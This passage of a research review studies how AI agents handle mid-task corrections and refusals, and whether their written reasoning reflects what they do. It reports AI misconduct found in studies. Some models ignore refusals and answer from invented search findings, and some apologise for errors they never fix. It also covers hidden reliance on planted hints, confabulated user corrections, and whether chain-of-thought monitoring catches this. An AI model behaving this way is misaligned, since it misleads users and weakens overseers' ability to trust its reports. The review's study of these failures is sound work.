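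These rates overstate what the guidance achieved, because some agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues saw agents correct themselves before late guidance reached them. In a separate comparison, the observer found a problem in 15.1% of its checks when it gave guidance and in 18.6% when it only watched, a much smaller improvement than a 90% recovery rate suggests. In a 15-day test on live traffic, developers with the system had to step in 4.2% less often per session. In a hand-labelled sample of runs that did not recover, 37% failed because the agent ignored the guidance.

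In the code review, the observer repeated the user's earlier request, so the agent only had to return to its original instructions, whereas the manager is adding a new condition halfway through. The Meta team also did not compare guidance that named the tool with guidance that did not, so Wink shows that agents often follow such a message, but not how much of the effect comes from naming the tool.

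### When the agent ignores the refusal

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied what agents do when a search tool refuses to return results. They used 557 factual questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and for each question they removed the articles that contained the answer. No search could then succeed, and the right response was "unknown". In place of search results, the tool returned one of five texts:

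- a bare code meaning "no result"
- an empty list
- the code and an explanation that the search had found nothing reliable
- the same explanation, with a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown"
- the usual irrelevant passages, under a warning that they might not be relevant.

Three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly accepted the refusal. With an ordinary search tool, they answered "unknown" to 24.4% of the questions on average. The average rose to 79.5% with the bare code, 83.7% with the explanation and 92.5% with the suggestion. The suggestion made the most difference for Haiku. On one of the two question sets, it answered "unknown" to 34.2% of the questions with the explanation alone and 69.6% with the suggestion added.

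The warning had almost no effect, at 29.2%, because the agents could still read the passages below it and used them. If the press article is already in the transcript, a steering message such as "Press figures may be unreliable" resembles that warning, and the agent may go on taking numbers from the article. Rejecting the search keeps the article out of the transcript. If it is too late for that, "don't use any figure from the article" is a clearer instruction, though the experiment did not test an outright ban on text that the agent can still read.

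Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the study, largely ignored the refusal. They answered "unknown" to 1.4% of the questions with the ordinary tool, 3.2% with the explanation and about 6% with the suggestion. Instead they answered from memory. With the explanation, they were right on 39% of the questions and wrong or evasive on about 43%. Search-R1, an open model, almost never answered "unknown" either. Its developers had trained it to search by rewarding correct answers but not admissions of ignorance. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

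If the manager refuses the web search while the finance database is down, a model of this kind might fill in last quarter's regional revenue from memory, and those figures would probably be out of date or invented. The refusal in the experiment came from a tool, though, and a model may respect a person's refusal more. The agents also had a good reason to answer, because the user had asked a question and they sometimes knew the answer.

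Chandradevan and colleagues also kept the ordinary search tool and added a sentence to the developer's instructions, requiring the answer "unknown" when the results held no evidence. This raised Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to 17.3%, well above their score with any wording of the refusal. For the other three models, the added sentence was much weaker than the refusal, at 32.3%. The best place for an instruction therefore depends on the model.

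In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same guidance in two different places. After a tool call failed, a program added a sentence of guidance, for example that a retry would probably succeed or that the agent should stop and tell the user. The program put the sentence either at the end of the tool's result or in a new user message, together with a short description of the failed call. Ten of the 13 models took the right next action more often when the guidance was in the user message.

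If the agent disregards the reason given with a rejection, the manager can therefore resend the same sentence as a steering message, which the model reads as a user message. The evidence is indirect, because a program sent the guidance after an error and none of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But trying it takes the manager very little effort.

The fourth kind of content in the manager's table, an instruction for the rest of the task, has the least evidence. The closest test is of the sentence in the developer's instructions, which applied to every search in a question and had a small to moderate effect. The main argument for such an instruction is the revenue example, where adding "for both quarters" to the correction rules out a mix of sources.

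### The rejected call in the transcript

A rejection leaves the search call in the transcript, whatever the manager types. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that such a record can make the same call more likely in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Most of the tests took place in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and similar things. Each one started from a transcript of a task in progress and a call that would fail at that point, for example because it lacked a required argument.

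Gumaan measured how the record of the failure changed the model's tendency to make the same call, which he named the corrective gain:

gain = log P(failed call, before the attempt) − log P(failed call, after the attempt and its error are in the transcript)

P is the probability that the model writes exactly that call next. A positive gain means that the model became less likely to repeat the call, as an error message is meant to ensure. The gain was negative for all six models, so they became more likely to repeat it. The average was −17.4 in natural logarithms, or about −1.03 per token (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), which makes the odds of each token 2.8 times as high.

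Gumaan also compared the probability of the failed call with those of the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the total rose from 6% to 54% once the transcript contained the failure. When the models always wrote their most probable next token, they repeated the failed call word for word on 19% of items on average, up from 0% before the attempt. The three SmolLM2 models repeated it on 43%, 41% and 27% of items, one Qwen model on 3%, and the other two models never did.

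The models might have misunderstood the error, or they might have copied text from their context. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." Any rise in the call's probability after this reply must come from copying, because nothing marks the call as wrong. Any further change when the error replaces the neutral reply comes from the error's meaning. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, copying added 11.7 to the log probability of the failed call. The error's meaning added another 2.2, although it should have made the call less likely. Across all the models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

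If copying is the main cause, better wording can't help much, and the test results are consistent with this. Longer and more helpful error messages hardly changed the probability that the model repeated a failed call, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. But when the harness replaced the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong, 76% of the effect disappeared. Just the note "[attempt 1 failed]" worked about as well. Two failures of the same call in a row made the problem worse, so a user who has rejected the same call from a small model twice has little reason to expect a third rejection to work better.

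These were tool errors, not user refusals, but the transcript looks much the same in both cases, with the model's own call followed by text saying that it did not work. Model size is a bigger obstacle to applying the result, because the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and Gumaan declined to predict where it would disappear.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that, on two sets of questions, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call with the same arguments in 30% to 45% of tasks when it planned one step at a time, but in only 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned the whole task ahead. The counts do not show that the recorded call caused the repetition, since the model may have come up with the same bad idea again.

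The results from Woo and colleagues point the other way. The correct response to a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, is to repeat the call. When the failed call and its error stayed in the transcript, five of their first six models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, even though copying would have led them to repeat it. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated it 98% of the time. So for most models of this size, a rejected search in the transcript is probably not much of a danger in itself.

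Rewinding removes the rejected call altogether, and *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) offers a theory of why this might help. In Yang's model, an agent is more likely to make an error at each step when the transcript contains a failed attempt. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is (1 − e)^T for an error rate e and T steps. According to Gumaan, Yang estimated from a set of coding tasks that the error rate was 7.1 times higher after a failure. At that ratio, an agent with a 1% error rate on a clean transcript completes a ten-step task 90% of the time, and 48% of the time after a failure.

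When Gumaan let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself, it repeated failed calls most often when the harness deleted each failed step and let it try again. In that setup, 80% of its failed calls were exact copies of an earlier failed call, compared with 31% with the ordinary transcript. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the same transcript produced the same call. A model that chooses with some randomness would vary more, but the same request, tools and earlier steps would still make the same mistake likely.

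Replacing the failed call with a description lowered repetition to 16%, and blocking the exact text of the call lowered it to 8%. Neither helped the model solve more tasks. Instructing the model not to repeat calls had no clear effect on repetition, but task success rose from 42% to 58%. Gumaan offers no firm explanation.

Other tests of removing the failure also had discouraging results. In a trial in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), the agent got a fresh transcript but kept its files, including any wrong edits. It succeeded in none of 20 attempts, against one of 20 without the reset. That is too few attempts to show harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

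Woo and colleagues removed the failed call and its result, then added a description of the failure, with guidance, to the user's original request. For most models, but not the Llama models, this worked as well as keeping the failure and putting the same text in a new user message. When an error could not be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B stopped and told the user in 95% of cases with the ordinary transcript, 2% after the removal and 100% with the new message. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 0 of 60 cases after the removal, even with "Do not call any tool again." added, but in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed call.

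They also inserted errors into recorded sessions of a real coding agent, where removing a failed call can discard useful context. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right next action in 57.8% of cases when the failed call stayed and in 45.6% when it was removed. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the rates were 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could be chance. There were only six sessions, so even the larger gap is uncertain.

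For the manager, then, rewinding just to remove the rejected call is not worth doing unless the model is very small. The better reason to rewind is to remove the press article, whose figures look usable and may end up in the report. None of these experiments measured that benefit, because they removed errors, not plausible wrong answers.

A manager who does rewind to the step before the web search has to add something new, such as "Use the finance database for both quarters, because the figures have to match the audited accounts." Otherwise, the agent chooses a tool after reading the same request that led to the search, and it may well search the web again.

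## Checking whether the agent's plan changed

After the manager types "use the finance database, not web search", the agent's next call shows only whether it switched tools. The manager has to check separately what the agent did about the press article it had already read, the table it had filled with the article's figures and the email it was about to send. These checks matter because, in recent tests, agents usually reacted sensibly to a changed instruction but often handed in work that didn't match it.

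### What a revised plan requires

To change its plan, an agent has to find all the work that depended on the corrected choice, discard or redo it, keep what is still valid and adjust the remaining steps. Suppose the manager's steering message arrives when the revenue report is almost done. The agent has taken the list of regions and the colleagues' addresses from the personnel system, found the press article, compared the two quarters in a table and drafted the email. The article combines the southern and western regions, so the table has a single row for both. The draft begins "Revenue grew in every region."

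| Work so far | Depends on the web search? | Agent that only swaps the next call | Agent that repairs the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and addresses | No | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Last quarter's figures | Yes | Takes them from the database | Takes them from the database |
| Previous quarter's figures | Yes | Keeps the article's | Takes them from the database |
| Growth rates | Yes, through the figures | Recalculates them from two sources | Recalculates them from the database |
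| One row for south and west | Yes, through the article's layout | Adds the two regions together to fit the row | Gives each region its own row |
| Opening sentence | Yes, through the growth rates | Keeps it | Rewrites it, because northern revenue fell |
| Sending the email | Yes | Sends it | Sends it after naming the database as the source |

The first agent again reports growth in the northern region, where revenue fell. Its opening sentence agrees with its table, so rereading the email would not reveal the mistake. The merged row is easier still to miss, because it would stay even if the agent replaced every figure from the article. To catch it, the agent would have to remember why it laid out the table that way.

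An agent can also discard too much. It might start the report again from nothing, repeat the lookups in the personnel system and forget that the manager had asked for a comparison. *Take It From Here* (2026), a test of coding agents that take over someone else's project, describes a case in which a client asked Claude Opus 5.5 to move the battery connector to the back of a circuit board. The agent's list of requirements had included eight mounting holes and their size. Its updated list left out the whole entry on mechanical layout, although the client had not withdrawn any of it. In 312 cases, no configuration produced an entirely correct set of requirements after the client's request, though one wrong detail was enough to fail.

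The manager can check for both mistakes in the record of tool calls. The report needs two quarters, so the record should include database queries for both quarters made after the correction. It also helps to ask the agent which call each figure came from and compare its answer with the record, because the answer may be wrong.

### InterruptBench: changing the request during a web task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents finish a task after the user changes the request partway through. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, a shop's management system and a map service. Earlier tests had interrupted models while they reasoned about text-only problems, where there is no half-filled form or open page to correct.

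Each task already had a request and a known correct result. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the request in three ways and wrote a follow-up message for each, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand:

- In an addition, the first request leaves something out and the message supplies it.
- In a revision, the first request contains a mistake, such as a wrong date, and the message corrects it.
- In a retraction, the first request has an unnecessary condition and the message removes it.

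The first request and the message together always amount to the original task, so the original check for success still applies. Zou and colleagues first let the agent carry out the incomplete or mistaken request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message after 60% of those actions and let the agent continue. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, a Qwen3 model, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 3.

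Their main measure is SR(k), the share of tasks that the agent finishes within k actions of the message:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent takes after the message before it succeeds at task i. The bracket is 1 if τᵢ is at most k and 0 otherwise. If the agent solves a task four actions after the message, that task counts towards SR(4) and every later value, so the curve can't fall as k grows. Tasks the agent never solves don't count towards any value.

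For all three types of message, the curves rise steeply at first and level off at around ten actions. With additions, Opus 4.5 reaches about 50% by the tenth action and 55% by the thirtieth, so the last twenty actions add fewer than ten tasks. Sonnet 4.5 rises from about 40% to 44% and Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. The other three models end between 20% and 30%. An agent that doesn't successfully act on the message soon after reading it probably never will. But these tasks are short, with a default limit of 30 model calls, and a coding agent that works for hundreds of steps may need longer.

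The 55% can be worked out from the published counts, which compare each interrupted run with a run that never received the message. Both had to meet the final version of the request. For Opus 4.5, the counts are:

| Outcome for Claude Opus 4.5 | Additions | Revisions | Retractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved only with the message | 70 | 86 | 41 |
| Solved with and without it | 21 | 3 | 44 |
| Solved only without the message | 1 | 1 | 6 |
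| Failed either way | 73 | 75 | 74 |
| Solved with the message, of 165 | 91 (55%) | 89 (54%) | 85 (52%) |

With additions, the message rescued 70 tasks and the agent solved another 21 in both runs, which makes 91 of 165. (The captions for revisions and retractions swap the labels for rescued and broken tasks, but only the definition in the main text fits the success curves.)

The 73 tasks that failed either way may have failed because the agent didn't act on the message or because it couldn't have done the task in any case. The second explanation probably covers many of them, since the three versions of a task have the same final request and the number of these failures hardly changes between versions. The published counts don't show whether the same tasks fail each time. The agents also put more effort into these tasks when they had received the message. With additions, Haiku 4.5 wrote about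 2,600 more tokens and Sonnet 4.5 about 1,100 more.

The message seems to have made the agent fail a few tasks that it had solved without it. With additions, this happened on one to five tasks per model. Sonnet 4.5 failed four, and on those it took almost 22 more actions on average than in the successful runs. Some of these failures may be chance, because an agent that solves a task once can fail it the next time even without an interruption.

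An agent can acknowledge a correction and still report an outdated result, as happened in one task on the map service. The user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University, and the agent began planning the route from downtown Pittsburgh. The user then added that the trip should start at Randyland, an art museum in the city. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the "From" field, so the page still showed the old route, and the agent reported the time difference for that route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the site recalculate both routes before answering. In the manager's task, the same failure would be an agent that replies "Understood, I'll use the finance database" and then sends the table it had already filled in from the article.

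Zou and colleagues also tried sending the message at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through. Opus 4.5 did worst with the earliest message (47%) and best with the latest (57%). The researchers conclude that large models can repair work in progress, while smaller ones are hindered by it. This evidence is weakened by the results for Sonnet 4.5, which did best with the earliest message (47%, against 42% with the latest). The published table also gives Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 identical results on all five websites at three of the four positions, which must be a copying error for at least one of them.

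### Does a finished task mean a revised plan?

InterruptBench can't fully answer the manager's question, because its messages contain information that the agent needs. An agent that never learns that the trip starts at Randyland can hardly give the right answer. When a message turns a failure into a success, part of the gain comes from the information and part from how well the agent revises its earlier work. Zou and colleagues describe the messages as informational and say that they don't invalidate earlier progress, though they sometimes do, as with the walking route. The user never objects to a tool in these messages. In a test with three messages per task, success rose with nearly every message, as expected when each one adds missing information.

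To separate the two effects, the agent would have to do the same tasks with the complete, correct request from the start. The difference between that score and the interrupted score would be how much revising lowers performance. InterruptBench has no such runs. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested desktop agents with and without user messages, but on different tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 27.6% of the 152 interactive tasks and 31.6% of the 386 ordinary ones, but the gap may exist only because the interactive tasks were harder.

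Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, did make the comparison, with eight more recent models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In their benchmark, IntentFlux, a simulated user describes a task over a conversation, replacing some details and withdrawing others before asking for the result. The models got between 58% and 64% of 125 tasks entirely right when they received the final request in a single message, but only between 18% and 26% after the conversations with the most changes. Even after the conversations with the fewest changes, Opus 4.7 got 34% right, compared with 59% from a single message.

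The length of the conversation explains little of this drop. In a control, the user gave the final request at the start and then confirmed every turn that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for an equally long conversation in which the request changed. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also reports large drops across model families when a request was revealed, revised or redirected over several turns.

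Zhang and colleagues suggest that outdated details can keep affecting the model indirectly. A detail may have led the model to a conclusion or choice that stays in the conversation after the user withdraws the detail, as the merged row for south and west would. When they gave one model an exact statement of the current request but left the old conversation in its transcript, it scored 0.549, up from 0.367 unaided but still far below its single-message score.

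The tool-call tasks, where the answer is a correctly written call, were an exception. Their scores rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.705, as the number of changes grew. This fits the idea that getting the next call right is the easy part, though a frequent mistake was to put the new value in the wrong argument. An important difference from the manager's situation is that most of the changes in IntentFlux come before the agent has done any work. IntentFlux measures whether a model loses track of the request, but an agent corrected halfway through also has to repair the results of its earlier work.

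### Results from agents on the live web

The best evidence on current models comes from *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 181 web tasks in which the user adds requirements or replaces earlier ones. Some replacements depend on what the agent finds. For example, overnight flights become acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

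The user's message arrives when the agent reaches a stage that every successful run must pass, such as seeing the first list of flights. A message sent at a fixed position, such as InterruptBench's 60%, can reach agents at very different stages of the task. On average, the first stage came 57% of the way through a run, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. In half of the tasks, the earliest and latest agents reached it at least 36 percentage points apart.

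DynaRev separately measures something close to an action change and a plan change. After each message, a judging model decided whether the agent's next few steps fitted the new request. All five models passed this test 67% to 69% of the time, but they met all the requirements in only 28% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 43% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) of tasks. Opus 5.5 did so in 36.5%.

A good first response also predicted the outcome poorly. When Opus 5.5 responded well to a message, it eventually met 68% of the requirements in that message, compared with 63% when it responded badly. The difference was largest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 59% and 47%. A database query straight after the manager's correction is a weak sign that the final report will be right.

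Some of these failures have nothing to do with the change, since the tasks are hard even with a fixed request. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, once with everything stated at the start and once with the additions arriving along the way. Across five models, the later additions improved the score in 48 of 150 pairs, worsened it in 42 and made no difference in 60. Opus 5.5 did worse with late additions and needed 11 to 14 more steps on average, while GPT-6.1 Sol did better. Late requirements therefore aren't always harmful. They usually were in the IntentFlux conversations, but there the user also replaced and withdrew things. The manager's correction is similar to those changes, because it makes a source and everything taken from it obsolete.

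If the plan hasn't changed after one correction, a second may not help much. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) covers 685 runs in which coding agents received two rounds of feedback on their work. The benchmark tested whether everything the user had asked for so far worked. The second round of feedback helped little on this measure, though the effect varied between models.

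### Continue, restart or go back

An agent that receives a correction can carry on from where it is, start again, or return to a point before the mistake. The researchers compared several ways of handling a change on a subset of the DynaRev tasks, all with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a limit of 100 steps. They scored each one by the average share of requirements met.

| What happened when the user's message arrived | Score | Steps |
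|---|---|---|
| The agent carried on with the original request and the message | 0.647 | 50.3 |
| It carried on with a rewritten request that included the change | 0.718 | 44.9 |
| The harness cleared its history but kept the browser as it was | 0.648 | 53.6 |
| The harness cleared its history and reset the browser | 0.586 | 59.7 |
| The harness did both and gave it the rewritten request | 0.525 | 61.5 |

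In the DynaRev comparison, the simplest change worked best: one current version of the request replaced the original and its amendments, and the agent kept all its work. The comparison used a single model, which also judged the results, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In IntentFlux, a system that kept an up-to-date list of what the user wanted raised one model's score from 0.367 to 0.467, but a simpler recap of the conversation with the same computing budget did about as well. So the manager would send the whole request again in its new form: "Compare last quarter's revenue by region with the quarter before, taking both quarters from the finance database, and email the summary to the team."

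Starting over lost useful work, and some agents used up their steps repeating it. But *GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that restarting can work better than continuing. The study turned tasks in mathematics, database queries, web search, programming and research into seven-turn conversations in which the user completed, extended or revised the request. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agents that restarted at each change solved more of the search and programming tasks than agents that continued, in all three harnesses tested. On search tasks in the OpenHands harness, restarting solved 39% and continuing 27%. Which works better probably depends on how much of the earlier work is still right and how much effort it takes to repeat.

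GitHarness takes the third option. After each successful turn, it saves the current request together with the state of the work. When the user changes something, a model works out the full new request and picks the saved state that fits it best. The agent resumes from that state and updates the affected parts, or starts fresh if no saved state fits. This method solved 57% of the same search tasks, and it beat plain continuation in all 30 combinations of model, harness and type of task.

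Choosing the right earlier state made a large difference. In another harness, GitHarness solved 74% of the programming tasks. When the researchers forced it to resume from the latest state every time, it solved 44% and used about three and a half times as many tokens. The conversations are artificial because a language model helped write them. Yang and colleagues also warn that returning to a compatible state does not guarantee the agent will leave unaffected work alone.

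This is some evidence for the kind of rewinding that would help the manager, which removes a plausible result rather than an error message. Going back to just before the web search keeps the regions and addresses and removes the article, the table and the draft, which are the parts that depended on the search. But this works so well only because the useful lookups came before the search.

### Correcting the whole plan or one part of it

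Some agents write out their plan before they act, and the user can correct it at that point. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a language model revises such a plan from human feedback. Each plan is a diagram of small tasks, with arrows showing which tasks need the results of others. Each task is assigned to an agent that specialises in code, mathematics, web search or common-sense questions. The researchers introduced various errors into 200 correct plans to produce 1,150 faulty ones, each with a plain-language instruction describing the repair. GPT-4o then revised the plans by one of four methods.

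In the first method, it saw the whole plan and wrote a new one. In the second, it saw and rewrote only the part that the user had selected, and in the third it rewrote the same part but could see the rest. In the last, it produced a list of edits, such as "add this step" or "delete that arrow", which a program then applied one by one. For the mathematics problems, the researchers also ran the revised plans and checked the final answers:

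| Repair needed | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten | Selected part rewritten with the whole plan in view | List of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a step to a different agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| Average, including one further type of repair | 84% | 55% | 66% | 55% |

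These figures cover only the plans that still fitted together after the revision. The list of edits produced an invalid operation in 53 of 250 cases. Counting those as failures lowers its average from 55% to about 44%. An early mistake in the list could make later edits wrong, because the model had to keep track of a plan that changed with every edit.

The manager's correction is most like giving a step to a different agent, which all four methods handled fairly well. Their results differed more when the repair affected several connected steps. For example, a plan for the revenue report might get both quarters' figures from the web in one step, while the database needs a separate query for each quarter. The correction then adds a step, and if the manager comments only on the search step, the new query may not be connected to the comparison. It's safer for the manager to comment on the whole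 plan and mention the comparison as well as the source.

A model that rewrites the whole plan may change steps nobody complained about, but here 97% to 100% of the other steps stayed the same. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and newer ones may handle partial revisions better. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the instructions for the whole plan identified steps by number, while the instructions for a selected part referred only to the selection. And the plans hadn't run yet when the feedback arrived, so there were no outdated results to deal with.

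He and colleagues also watched 13 people from a research lab repair faulty plans. Ten preferred to inspect the plan thoroughly before running it, and three ran it early to see what failed. Participants told the model what to do in 169 of their 178 written feedback messages and described what was wrong in only a few. They checked intermediate results carefully at first, but began accepting anything that looked plausible as they tired. A manager who approves reports all day could easily do the same with the first agent's email, which looks entirely plausible.

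### Replanning after a tool failure

Agents also have to replan when a tool breaks, and researchers have studied this more than user corrections. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with simulated tools for travel, finance, office work and similar areas. They ran each task once without faults and four more times with a fault in one tool. The fault was either open, such as an error code, or silent, such as a negative number of items in stock. It was also either temporary, so that a retry would succeed, or permanent. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

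An agent counted as recovered if it retried after a temporary fault, found another route around a permanent one, or stopped when no other route existed. When warned in their instructions that tools might fail, the models recovered from 81% of open temporary faults and 38% of open permanent ones. They recovered from about 28% of silent temporary faults and about 18% of silent permanent ones. The agents mostly trusted correctly formatted results and passed them on to later steps.

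An agent may have to change more after a user's correction than after a tool error. When a tool returns an error, the agent only has to replace the failed step, because the task is the same and the call produced nothing to build on. The press article came from a search that worked, and the agent may have used it in half a dozen places before the manager objects. This is more like a silent fault, except that the manager has told the agent about the problem. The agent is spared the hardest part of ToolMaze, noticing the fault, but it still has to find where it used the article. Agents that score well on ordinary tool errors may therefore still do badly after a correction.

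The effect of the warning suggests that alerting the agent matters a lot. Without the warning, Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing went wrong and 6% when a tool silently returned a wrong result once. With it, the model completed 28% of the tasks with that fault. The warning was general and didn't name the faulty tool, whereas the manager knows which result is wrong and can name it: "Discard everything you took from the press article, including the layout of the table."

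## Checking whether the agent's reasoning changed

Suppose the manager's message gave a reason this time: "Use the finance database, not web search, because our own figures have to match our internal records." The agent fixes the whole revenue report. The manager wants to know whether the agent will also choose the right tool on the next task.

After a correction, an agent may seem to have changed its reasoning because it writes "You're right, I should have used internal data", repeats the point about internal records in its visible reasoning, or picks the right tool for a new question that the manager never mentioned. Only the last counts as a change in reasoning, because an agent can apologise or repeat a reason without acting on it.

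### Apologies without repairs

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, recorded separately whether agents told the user about an error and whether they fixed it. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. Twelve models took over right after an error, with one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a plan to repair it.

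In the customer service tasks, which had a simulated user, 11 of the 12 models corrected nothing until they received the plan. With the plan, six models reported the error to the user in more than 60% of their runs, but several of these rarely corrected it. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b reported the error in 61% of runs and corrected it in none. Qwen3-4B reported it in 67% and corrected it in 17%.

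The plan included an instruction to explain the error to the user, so some agents admitted the error only because they were following it. The percentages cover only the 18 errors for which Dokme and colleagues had found a working repair, and a language model judged the admissions.

An apology from a stronger model is somewhat more reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol told the user about the error in 74% of runs without a plan. When given only an error's location, it fixed 14 of 38 errors, though some of the 38 may have been impossible to fix. In nine of its 11 complete recoveries, it made the repair before reporting it.

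*AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for describing how agents behave on everyday tasks, also treats what an agent says after criticism and how it repairs its work as separate habits. It records how the agent frames its revision, from open admission to silent compliance, and whether it rechecked the affected work. Agents that claim a recheck without showing it have their own label.

### Reasons in the reasoning text

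The reasoning text can omit what drove a choice and include reasons that didn't affect it, even though it seems more trustworthy than an apology because the model writes it before it acts.

Researchers usually test for omissions in a model's reasoning by planting a hint. They put an answer near the question, check whether the model switches to it, and then check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Emmons and colleagues argued the same year that models can hide an influence only if they can use it without working anything out. When they replaced the plain hint with one that required a calculation, the Gemini models they tested mostly stopped following it, and often wrote about it when they did follow it.

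In the newest check, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could normally answer, with a wrong answer planted as the hint. All 11 followed the plain hint more often than chance would explain, frequently without mentioning it.

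The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it gave that answer with no hint. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 3 points. When hints required a calculation, the rate of following them without saying so fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always said so.

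Choosing between a web search and a database takes no calculation, so the manager's correction resembles the plain hint. The agent can obey the correction without writing down the reason for it, so leaving the reason out doesn't show that the agent ignored it.

Where the manager's reason appears in the transcript also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, together with signs of the user's leaning. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. The answers followed the user's leaning at broadly similar rates in every condition, between 43% and 58% on average. But when the text was in the user's message, all 15 models more often wrote down their decision to follow the user's leaning. The gap ranged from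 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

The model receives the reason for a denial in place of a tool result, so the reason may likewise shape the agent's choice without appearing in its reasoning. But the experiment tested opinions and successful tool calls, not denials.

When an agent's written reasoning looks right to a manager, the bigger worry is that the reasons are invented. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps looked like a normal derivation, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the 4 and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. Boppana and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

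A model can even invent a user's correction. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked the small model R1-Qwen-7B for a haiku about a quark and planted the concept "antibiotic" inside the model. When they warned it about the true topic, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user had first asked for a quark and then changed the request to antibiotics. It then wrote about antibiotics. Concepts aren't planted this way in ordinary use, but the case shows that a model's tidy account of what the user wanted can be false.

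However, reasoning text does influence what agents do. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small Qwen models tidy a folder without moving locked files. During the task, the agent was told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether it was now on or off, so it had to work that out from the history. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it wrote no reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each step.

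Mouseli and Moayedi then built 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With the reasoning it had written for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of the 114 pairs. But when they edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the action changed in one pair. The agent seemed to follow the conclusion and plan in its reasoning more than any single fact stated there. For the manager, a sentence about internal records therefore means little if the plan below it still begins with a web search.

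An agent can also state a rule correctly and then misapply it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker, where each step can be checked. Before every move, the agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance at which calling would pay off, its rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance at 42% and the minimum at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if the chance was more than five points above the minimum, but it called instead, because the hand seemed marginal.

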